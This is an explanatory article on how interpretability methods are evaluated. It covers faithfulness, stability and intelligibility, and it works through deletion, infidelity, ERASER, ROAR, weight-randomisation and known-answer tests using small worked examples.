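# Faithfulness, stability and intelligibility: how interpretability methods are evaluated

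## What are faithfulness, stability and intelligibility?

Interpretability methods try to explain what a trained machine-learning model does. A neural network turns its input into a prediction through a long chain of mathematical functions, and a doctor or a loan officer who read that chain would learn almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer. An explanation is most often a score for each part of the input, but it can also be a set of larger units, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit, or a description of the model's internal parts. Different methods can explain the same prediction differently, so researchers need a way to judge the explanations, and they often use three properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input, or another stated condition, changes slightly.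 Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use the explanation.

### One prediction, two explanations

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A hypothetical model scores film reviews from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) by applying the first rule that matches. A review containing "very good" scores 0.9; otherwise, one containing "nice" scores 0.7; otherwise, one containing "good" scores 0.6; and any other review scores 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" therefore scores 0.7, and an explanation should identify which words produced that score.

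One answer is "nice" alone, because that word is enough to produce 0.7 and the rule for "good" was never used. The other answer gives "nice" a weight of 0.4 and "good" a weight of 0.3. These weights are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation adds the two words to an empty review in both orders and averages each word's effect on the score. "Nice" raises the score from 0 to 0.7 if it comes first and from 0.6 to 0.7 if it comes after "good", so its weight is the average of 0.7 and 0.1, which is 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its weight is 0.3.

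Both answers are correct. Camburu calls "nice" on its own a pointwise explanation, since it covers what the model used on this one review. The pair of weights is a neighbourhood explanation, since it averages over versions of the review with words missing. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the 0.3 that the model relied on "good" here, or from "nice" alone that the score would collapse without that word, since it would drop only to 0.6.

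When a model's rules are visible, anyone can resolve such disagreements. Nobody has a list of rules for a large neural network, and explanations of these networks disagree widely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order.

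### The main explanation methods

Most of the disputed methods produce feature attributions: they give each input feature a score for its importance to one prediction. Most are also post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained model and leave it unchanged.

**Gradient saliency** is the earliest gradient method and among those that need the least computation. It takes the first derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, often dropping the sign. For an image, this measures how fast the "dog" score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how the method can fail using a model of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative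 is therefore 0, so the method gives the model's only feature no credit, even though that feature alone caused the output to rise.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model this gives coefficient times value, which is what the feature adds to the output. It does not fix the problem in the example above, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

**Integrated gradients** is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any information, such as an all-black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the derivatives along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature travelled:

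IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable model with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average derivative, ½, by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but they depend on the baseline. For the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂.

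**Occlusion** replaces part of the input with a neutral value and measures how far the output falls. In the film review, removing "nice" lowers the output by 0.1 and removing "good" doesn't change it, so occlusion gives a third set of numbers for the same prediction.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. They switch off random subsets of the pieces, run the model on each altered copy, and fit a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Since no user could follow thousands of contributions, they cap the number of pieces in the explanation.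 Their formula adds a penalty for unfaithfulness to a penalty for complexity, so the method trades faithfulness against intelligibility.

**SHAP** is the general version of the 0.4 and 0.3 scores above. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores and a base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating the scores exactly requires going through every subset of the features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. In practice, the software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

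**Concept-based explanations** replace raw features with larger units. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) point out that people rarely process an image pixel by pixel and instead rely on strokes and other larger features. An explanation of why a model read a digit as a 7 might give a high score to "diagonal stroke", where the methods above would colour in a few hundred pixels.

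### The three questions of 2018

That paper is also where the three properties appear together as a checklist. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had built a self-explaining model, one whose working quantities double as its explanation, and they wanted to compare it with the post-hoc methods. They put a question under each heading:

- Explicitness/intelligibility: "Are the explanations immediate and understandable?"
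- Faithfulness: "Are relevance scores indicative of 'true' importance?"
- Stability: "How consistent are the explanations for similar/neighboring examples?"

The double name for the first property is theirs. They assessed only that property by looking at examples, and they proposed measurements for the other two.

The quotation marks around "true" are also theirs, and they matter because researchers rarely have a record of what really drove the prediction to compare the explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models, where researchers fall back on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Intelligibility does have a reference point, but it varies with the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small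 network of probabilities, while a layperson may be happier with a short list of weighted features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue for stability in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) on the grounds that an explanation should hold in the area around an input if it is to be valid there, and that a reader who wants to predict what the model will do next needs the explanation to carry over to similar cases.

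An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others. A heat map that colours every pixel of every image the same shade of red is perfectly stable, but it has no connection to the model and contains nothing to understand. Real methods can come close to this. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, produces maps that look much the same after an experimenter replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Sarpong and Commey count this finding among the strongest criticisms of the method.

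At the other extreme, someone could print all the model's weights, or every number it computed to make one prediction. This explanation would be perfectly faithful, but Camburu remarks that it would be of no use to a human. If the network reacts sharply to small changes in its input, the printed computations will also be unstable.

An explanation can be intelligible without being faithful or stable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users can read the highlights at a glance and make better decisions with them, because highlighted content words indicate a correct answer. But the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided, and a second run would produce different ones.

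### Faithfulness and plausibility

The users in that imaginary experiment were responding to plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with human intuition. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and they give an example where the mistake would be harmful. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination, because nothing about it would raise suspicion. Such a system is easy to build. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote and attached to a model will learn to produce similar explanations, with no guarantee that the model works that way.

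They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. If people already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. This also rules out comparing an explanation with the words or pixels that human annotators marked as important, since annotators mark what the model ought to use. Camburu also distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. If a model gets an answer wrong for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will contain that reason.

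Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a model of this kind. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. When LIME marked the snow as the reason for a "wolf" classification, the explanation was faithful to the model, even though snow is a bad way to recognise wolves. A test that scored explanations by their agreement with human intuition would have given this one a low score because of a fault in the model.

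*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments with training that steers a model's explanations as well as its predictions. Two of the techniques improved plausibility more consistently than they improved a measure of faithfulness. Another could make the model handle changes in a misleading shortcut in the data better while lowering its faithfulness score. The experiments used planted shortcuts in a controlled setting, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models, but the results make it hard to justify using one score as a substitute for another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, arguing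 that persuasion is a goal of the explainer and should not count as a quality of the explanation.

### Does one property depend on another?

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, accept that plausibility and faithfulness differ, and try to put all the criteria in order. In their framework, an explanation must be both intelligible and faithful, at least up to some threshold, to be useful to its reader. They treat these two criteria as independent of each other. Stability is a prerequisite of faithfulness, because an unstable explanation is unlikely to match the model's internal state, and plausibility is a prerequisite of intelligibility, because people need it to make sense of an explanation. As an example of an implausible explanation, they describe a model that predicts a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

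Researchers have long linked stability to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to later work to determine whether the assumption holds.

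Stability can conflict with faithfulness, because some models change abruptly and a faithful account of such a model has to change abruptly too. When "nice" is deleted from the film review, the model's score falls only from 0.7 to 0.6, but the word responsible is now "good", under a different rule. If the score for "good" were 0.69, the two outputs would be nearly identical, yet the faithful pointwise explanation would still jump from one word to the other. A method that gave the same explanation both times would be more stable, but it would be wrong about at least one of the reviews. Pinto and Paquette concede something similar when they mention that a highly overfitted model, one that has learned the noise in its training data, might have explanations that are faithful but not very stable. They call this an edge case, but whether it is one depends on how often real networks behave this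 way.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already raised this problem in 2018. Suppose an image classifier relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, and the noise matters only in some images. They think whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject matter as well as the model should see only what the model uses consistently, so the explanation may need to be more stable than the model. This seems right, but leaving out pixels the model used makes the explanation less faithful, at least for that image. Instability is therefore good evidence against an explanation only when there is reason to think the model itself is stable near the input, and similar outputs are not enough to establish that.

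The other half of the ordering looks weaker. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their wolf classifier to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the model might be using, and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. The sample was small and the students were unusually well prepared, but they understood an implausible explanation and used it to recognize a flaw in the model. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes more generally that an explanation can be comprehensible and still seem implausible at first, particularly when it challenges the reader's beliefs.

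Making plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility is also in tension with Pinto and Paquette's claim that a faithful but implausible explanation is a sign that something is wrong with the model. If implausible explanations were unintelligible, nobody could use them to spot the problem. They could reply that snow is plausible in a looser sense, since anyone can imagine how it got into the training photographs. But then "plausible" would mean little more than "possible to make sense of", and plausibility would be part of the definition of intelligibility instead of a prerequisite for it.

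### Competing names

The original papers use inconsistent terms, which makes much of this harder to follow there. Pinto and Paquette trace part of the confusion to differences between two research communities. "Intelligibility" comes from human-computer interaction, where researchers use it for what machine-learning researchers call explainability or interpretability. Some definitions also combine two properties. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, defines plausibility to include both how persuasive an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. The wolf classifier is a good reason to keep persuasiveness and ease of understanding separate. The left-hand column below lists the terms worth remembering.

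| Term | Meaning | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation reflects what the model does | Fidelity, descriptive accuracy |
| Stability | How little the explanation changes when the input or another stated condition changes slightly | Robustness |
| Intelligibility | How well the intended reader can understand and use the explanation | Explicitness, comprehensibility |
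| Plausibility | How well the explanation agrees with human intuition, faithful or not | Persuasiveness |

"Robustness" needs the most care. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it for the stability of explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg list that usage among the terms related to faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses it for how well a model's predictions hold up when the data shift, which is a property of the model, not of an explanation. "Consistency" is also ambiguous, because it is both an everyday word for stability and the name of the third SHAP condition, which concerns a change in the model rather than nearby inputs.

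## How do researchers test whether an explanation is faithful?

Anyone can check an explanation of the film-review model because its rules are visible. With a trained neural network, researchers almost never know which features drove a prediction, so faithfulness tests use a substitute for true importance. In most tests, researchers change the input, or sometimes the model, and compare the result with what they would expect if the explanation were faithful.

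### Deletion tests

The most common substitute is the damage that removal does. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should lower the model's score faster than removing features at random. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a procedure for images:

1. Sort the regions of the image from most to least important according to the explanation.
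2. Fill the top region with random pixel values and record the model's score for the class it first predicted.
3. Do the same to the next region, leaving the earlier damage in place, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the drops in score over all steps and all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A larger value is better. In the film review, which scored 0.7, deleting "nice" and then "good" produces drops of 0, 0.1 and 0.7, for an AOPC of 0.27. The opposite order produces drops of 0, 0 and 0.7, for an AOPC of 0.23. Explanations that rank "nice" first therefore do better on this test.

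Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They destroyed 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels per image, about 16% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. Gradient saliency did worst, and on one dataset it did worse than a random ordering. All five authors had helped invent LRP, though they argue that the test does not use the principle behind LRP.

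A high AOPC shows that the model's score depends on the top-ranked regions more than on randomly chosen ones. It doesn't test the size of the importance scores, because the calculation uses only their order. Deletion can also miss features that substitute for each other. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, removing the head alone may leave the score unchanged.

Some researchers use the insertion test, which Sarpong and Commey describe alongside deletion. It reverses deletion by starting from a blurred or blank image and adding the most important features first. If the explanation is faithful, the score should rise quickly.

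### Correlation and infidelity

To test the sizes of the scores, a researcher can remove each feature separately, record the drop in the predicted probability, and calculate the correlation between the drops and the importance scores:

faithfulness = corr(φᵢ, p(x) − p(x without feature i))

where φᵢ is the score that the explanation gives to feature i. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this test to compare LIME and SHAP with their self-explaining model. Removing a pixel from an ordinary image network means inventing a replacement for it, such as black. In their model, they could instead set a concept's coefficient to zero, which they consider a more reliable form of removal. It also gives their model an advantage, since its output is a sum of concept terms and deleting a term changes the sum by exactly that term.

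A correlation near 1 shows that the scores are roughly proportional to the effects of removing single features, but not that their scale is right, since doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Occlusion gets a perfect correlation if the test uses the same replacement value, because its scores are the drops in output themselves. Removing one feature at a time reveals little about features that work together. A variant called Sensitivity-N addresses this by removing groups of features and correlating the drop in output with the sum of their scores.

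Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

INFD = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The vector I lists the random amounts that the tester subtracts from the input features. Multiplying each amount by the feature's score and adding up the products gives Iᵀφ, the predicted drop in the model's output. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). The best possible infidelity is zero. Unlike a correlation, infidelity gets worse if the scores have the wrong scale.

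The result depends on which changes the tester chooses. The film review shows how much, if each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent:

| Scores for "nice" and "good" | Infidelity, removing one word at a time | Infidelity, removing both words | Infidelity, all three removals equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.06 |
| All credit to "nice": 0.7 and 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.12 |
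| Occlusion: 0.1 and 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Occlusion is perfect in one column and the worst in the next. With all three removals, the best possible scores are 0.3 and 0.2. These still have an infidelity of 0.04 because no pair of fixed numbers can reproduce rules that interact.

Yeh and colleagues proved that each of several well-known methods has the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input: the gradient for tiny changes to single features, occlusion for setting single features to zero (once multiplied by the input), and Shapley values for removing subsets drawn from a particular distribution. Low infidelity therefore shows that an explanation predicts the model's response to the chosen changes, but not necessarily to others.

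In their experiments on images, they changed the input by removing square patches. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gradient times input had an infidelity of 15.99, integrated gradients 16.03 and SHAP 5.78. An explanation they designed to minimise this particular infidelity reached 2.27. That explanation was bound to do well, but the gap between SHAP and the gradient methods is informative because none of those methods was designed for this test.

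### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many explanations of text models are a selection of words, called a rationale, without any numbers. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the whole text x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

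A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words the model relied on should lower its confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly preserve the prediction. In the film review, "nice" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, since the word scores 0.7 by itself. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.1, because the model applies its rule for "good" when "nice" is deleted. Selecting both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 and keeps sufficiency at 0.

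A rationale that included the entire review would also do well, but it would explain nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control the length of the rationale. For methods that score every word, they take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They compared three ways of scoring words with random scores. For the two tasks below, their model combined BERT, a pretrained language network, with a second network whose attention weights set how much each word counts.

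| Source of the word scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Fact checking: comprehensiveness | Fact checking: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME did best on both tasks, and attention weights did hardly better than chance on fact checking. But LIME computes its scores by deleting random words and observing how the output changes. The test works in a similar way, which may explain some of LIME's lead.

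Good values on both measures show that the selected words are enough to produce the prediction and that the model loses confidence without them, but they can't show how the model combined the words. The two measures can also conflict with each other and with infidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of the three can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

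Some ERASER results are odd. On a reading-comprehension task, LIME's average sufficiency was −0.079, which means the model was more confident when given only fragments of the text than when given all of it. A model's response to fragments may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles whole texts.

### The out-of-distribution problem

Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in a network's training data, such as a photograph with a hundred squares of noise in it or a review with half its words missing. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and a network can behave erratically on them. When the network's score falls after a deletion, the missing feature may have been important, or the score may have fallen only because the damaged input was unusual.

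Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way. These reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels evidently still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs. By this comparison, lost information accounts for roughly 13 points of the original network's 76-point drop, and its unfamiliarity with damaged photographs accounts for the rest.

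This matters most when a tester compares methods, because their explanations select different shapes. Some mark one compact patch and others mark scattered dots, so the damaged images differ in how strange they are as well as in the information they have lost. If the images were all equally strange, the ranking of the methods might still be valid.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to make retraining part of the test. In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the tester:

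1. computes an explanation for every image in the training set and the test set;
2. replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 50% of them, with the average colour;
3. trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images;
4. measures its accuracy on the damaged test images, and compares this with the accuracy after random removal.

The new network is trained on images with this damage, so the damage is no longer outside its training data. Lower accuracy is better, because it means the explanation identified pixels the new network needed.

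This test takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 methods at five levels of removal on three collections of photographs, then repeated the test, keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. They made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all.

The standard methods (gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) all did worse than random removal at every level on every dataset. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which outlines the edges in an image without using the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal. Both make 15 noisy copies of an image and compute the gradient for each. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of those gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better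 than random removal.

A good ROAR score shows that the removed pixels held information about the correct label that the new network could not recover elsewhere, but not that the original network used those pixels. For example, a faithful explanation of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would mark the snow. If a tester deletes the snow and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the animals instead, and its accuracy may stay high. The faithful explanation would then get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and suggest testing many levels of removal so that accuracy falls sharply once the last redundant feature has gone.

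Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the same gap between information and use. They generated 16 features from the formula

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where the label depends only on whether z is positive, and η and ε are noise. The fixed vector a is nonzero for just four features, so only those four contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model soon fell. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to go. They take this as evidence for retraining, because the order was wrong and only ROAR exposed it.

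But the 12 uninformative features were useful to the original model. The noise η runs through all 16 features, so a linear model can use the uninformative ones to estimate the noise and subtract it from the informative ones. The least-squares solution generally gives the uninformative features nonzero weights. The drop without retraining was therefore partly a correct sign that the model relied on them. ROAR ranked the features by how much the data in them reveals about the label, rather than by how much the original model used them.

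Retraining also lets the new network use a clue that the original never had, the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. For example, if an explanation traces the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can use to recognize the bird.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) identifies a more serious fault in ROAR, which can favor an explanation that contains no information about the model. The paper proves this with images of two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label is the value of pixel 1. Suppose an explanation marks pixel 1 as the one the model uses in half the images, and pixel 2 in the other half. The tester removes the marked pixel from each image, so half the images still contain pixel 1, which reveals the label. A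 rule that always marks pixel 1, whatever the model does, gets a better ROAR score because the tester then removes pixel 1 from every image.

They then looked for the same fault in real photographs of birds, removing half of each image at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. The retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after scattered removal and 28% after the rectangle, although neither pattern was based on a model. This suggested that ROAR favours compact shapes. To check, they blurred the maps of existing methods, which makes the removed areas more compact but cannot add information about the network. In the paper's 2026 workshop version, blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also improved 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently.

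Blurring did not always help much, so compactness may not explain every ROAR result. But it does cast doubt on the results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in 2018. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels spread widely over the image, so the success of the two may come partly from the shape of what they remove.

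### Filling the gap, and training on masked inputs

A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the original network and make the altered input look more natural. The tester can use inpainting software to fill a region with content that fits its surroundings, instead of painting it grey. The result then depends on the software. If a dog's head is removed and the software draws a new one in its place, the model's score may not fall even though the head was important. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement, such as inpainting or noise. A test result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the replacement.

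The opposite approach is to prepare the model for the test. If a developer masks parts of the input during training, masked inputs are no longer strange to the finished model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a condition of faithfulness. Under its definition, an explanation must meet two requirements for a stated set of changes to the input:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of those changes to within a stated tolerance.
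- **Validity:** the model's training included such changes, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

By this standard, a deletion test on an ordinary image network can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because the network never trained on images with holes. Of the three remedies, this one deals with the problem most directly, since the tester examines the same model that people will use. However, developers have to plan for it during training. An auditor who receives a finished model could train it further on masked inputs, but would then be testing a different model from the one in use.

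### Randomising the model's weights

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. If an explanation reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Sarpong and Commey credit this check to Adebayo and colleagues, whose best-known result is that guided backpropagation fails it. The tester randomises the weights of one layer, or of several layers one after another, then recomputes the explanation and compares it with the original, usually by rank correlation. The explanation passes if the correlation is near 0.

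Yeh and colleagues ran the check on a ResNet-50, randomising only its final layer. The correlation between the maps before and after was 0.17 for gradient saliency and 0.18 for integrated gradients, so both methods passed. When the researchers ignored the scores' plus and minus signs and compared only their sizes, the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.61. Many published heat maps also leave out the sign. Such a map may look convincing largely because it follows the contents of the image, which stay the same whatever the final layer does. Some similarity is legitimate, though, because the earlier layers kept what they had learned.

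Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, because an explanation that stays the same after the model has lost its knowledge cannot be describing that knowledge. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and printed the output as importance scores would pass, since any change to the weights would produce completely different scores, but its explanations would be worthless. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient.

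### Tests with a known answer

The remaining option is to set up a test where the right answer is known in advance. In text classification, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol of this kind by Bastings and colleagues, in which researchers add the shortcut, verify that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the shortcut word ranks near the top of an explanation.

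Yeh and colleagues trained two models on pictures of birds and frogs with a caption beside them. They scrambled the pictures in one training set, so that one model relied on the caption and the other on the picture. They confirmed this by giving each model only half of the input. The caption model was right 98% of the time from the caption alone and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, from the picture alone. They then showed explanations to 16 people and asked which half the model was using. People were right 47% of the time with gradient saliency, which had an infidelity of 0.55, 53% with integrated gradients, at 0.35, and 88% with an explanation that minimised infidelity. This supports infidelity as a measure, although the researchers had defined it here by removing the left or right half of the image, the same two halves that people were asked to choose between.

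Researchers who design data for these experiments also need to verify what the model uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central objects. An explanation that correctly left them out would have scored lower against the intended answer, which included them.

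They avoided the problem by skipping training and setting the weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common colour among several coloured patches. It recognises whole numbers greater than i with small circuits built from ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0:

I₍>ᵢ₎(v) = ReLU(ReLU(v − i) − ReLU(v − i − 1))

For a whole number v, this equals 1 if v is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the circuit for "greater than N" from the one for "greater than N − 1" gives a detector for exactly N. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and later layers count its pixels. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and its designers know that every pixel in a patch matters equally and that the background doesn't matter.

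Researchers scored each method from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the known answer, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a nearly black grey. Occlusion was similarly sensitive to this choice. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the model's answer with those that counted against it.

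Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check three faithfulness tests, insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. They ranked the explanation methods by how well they matched the known answer and by their scores on each test, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network. One version ignores colours outside its design, and the other responds to them unpredictably to imitate a trained network's reaction to unfamiliar input.

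| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When the network's responses were unpredictable, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. The designers chose how erratic the network would be, so these figures do not estimate the error for a real network, and a colour counter is much simpler than a language model. But insertion reached only 0.42 even on the network that ignores unfamiliar colours, so out-of-distribution inputs cannot be the only source of error in these tests.

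## Why do faithfulness tests disagree, and how should one be chosen?

Few people who evaluate an explanation have a hand-built network with a known answer, and the tests they can run may rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A text of three words, A, B and C, is enough to show this. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
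| A and B | 0.8 |
| A | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 |

One explanation selects word A and another selects word C. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when it receives only the selected word. Lower is better, so A scores better with a drop of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for C. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model receives everything except the selected word. Higher is better here, so C scores better with a drop of 0.1, compared with 0 for A.

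Both calculations are correct. A nearly produces the full score by itself, but it isn't needed, because B and C together score just as high. C does little by itself, but the score falls without it. Which explanation is more faithful depends on whether "the model relied on this word" means that the word was enough or that it was needed.

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score and input, they rank a pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. Their proof for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness uses a model with four on-off features whose score never falls when a feature switches on, so the reversals don't depend on an erratic model. Of the three explanations they compare, the one with a perfect infidelity of 0 does worst on both of the other tests. Because a single case meets the definition, the proof doesn't show how often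 tests disagree in practice.

### Three choices inside a test

To find where the disagreement comes from, Shanklin and colleagues split each test into three parts:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs that the tester sets beside the original.
- **Assessment:** the response from the model that counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** the rule for combining the assessments into one number.

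In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], where ω is a comparison drawn from a distribution ν, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. Infidelity fits this form as follows:

1. Draw a random change I and compare the input x with x − I.
2. Calculate the drop that the explanation predicts, Iᵀφ, where φ is its list of scores. The assessment is −(f(x) − f(x − I) − Iᵀφ)², with a minus sign so that larger values are better.
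3. Take the mean over many draws of I.

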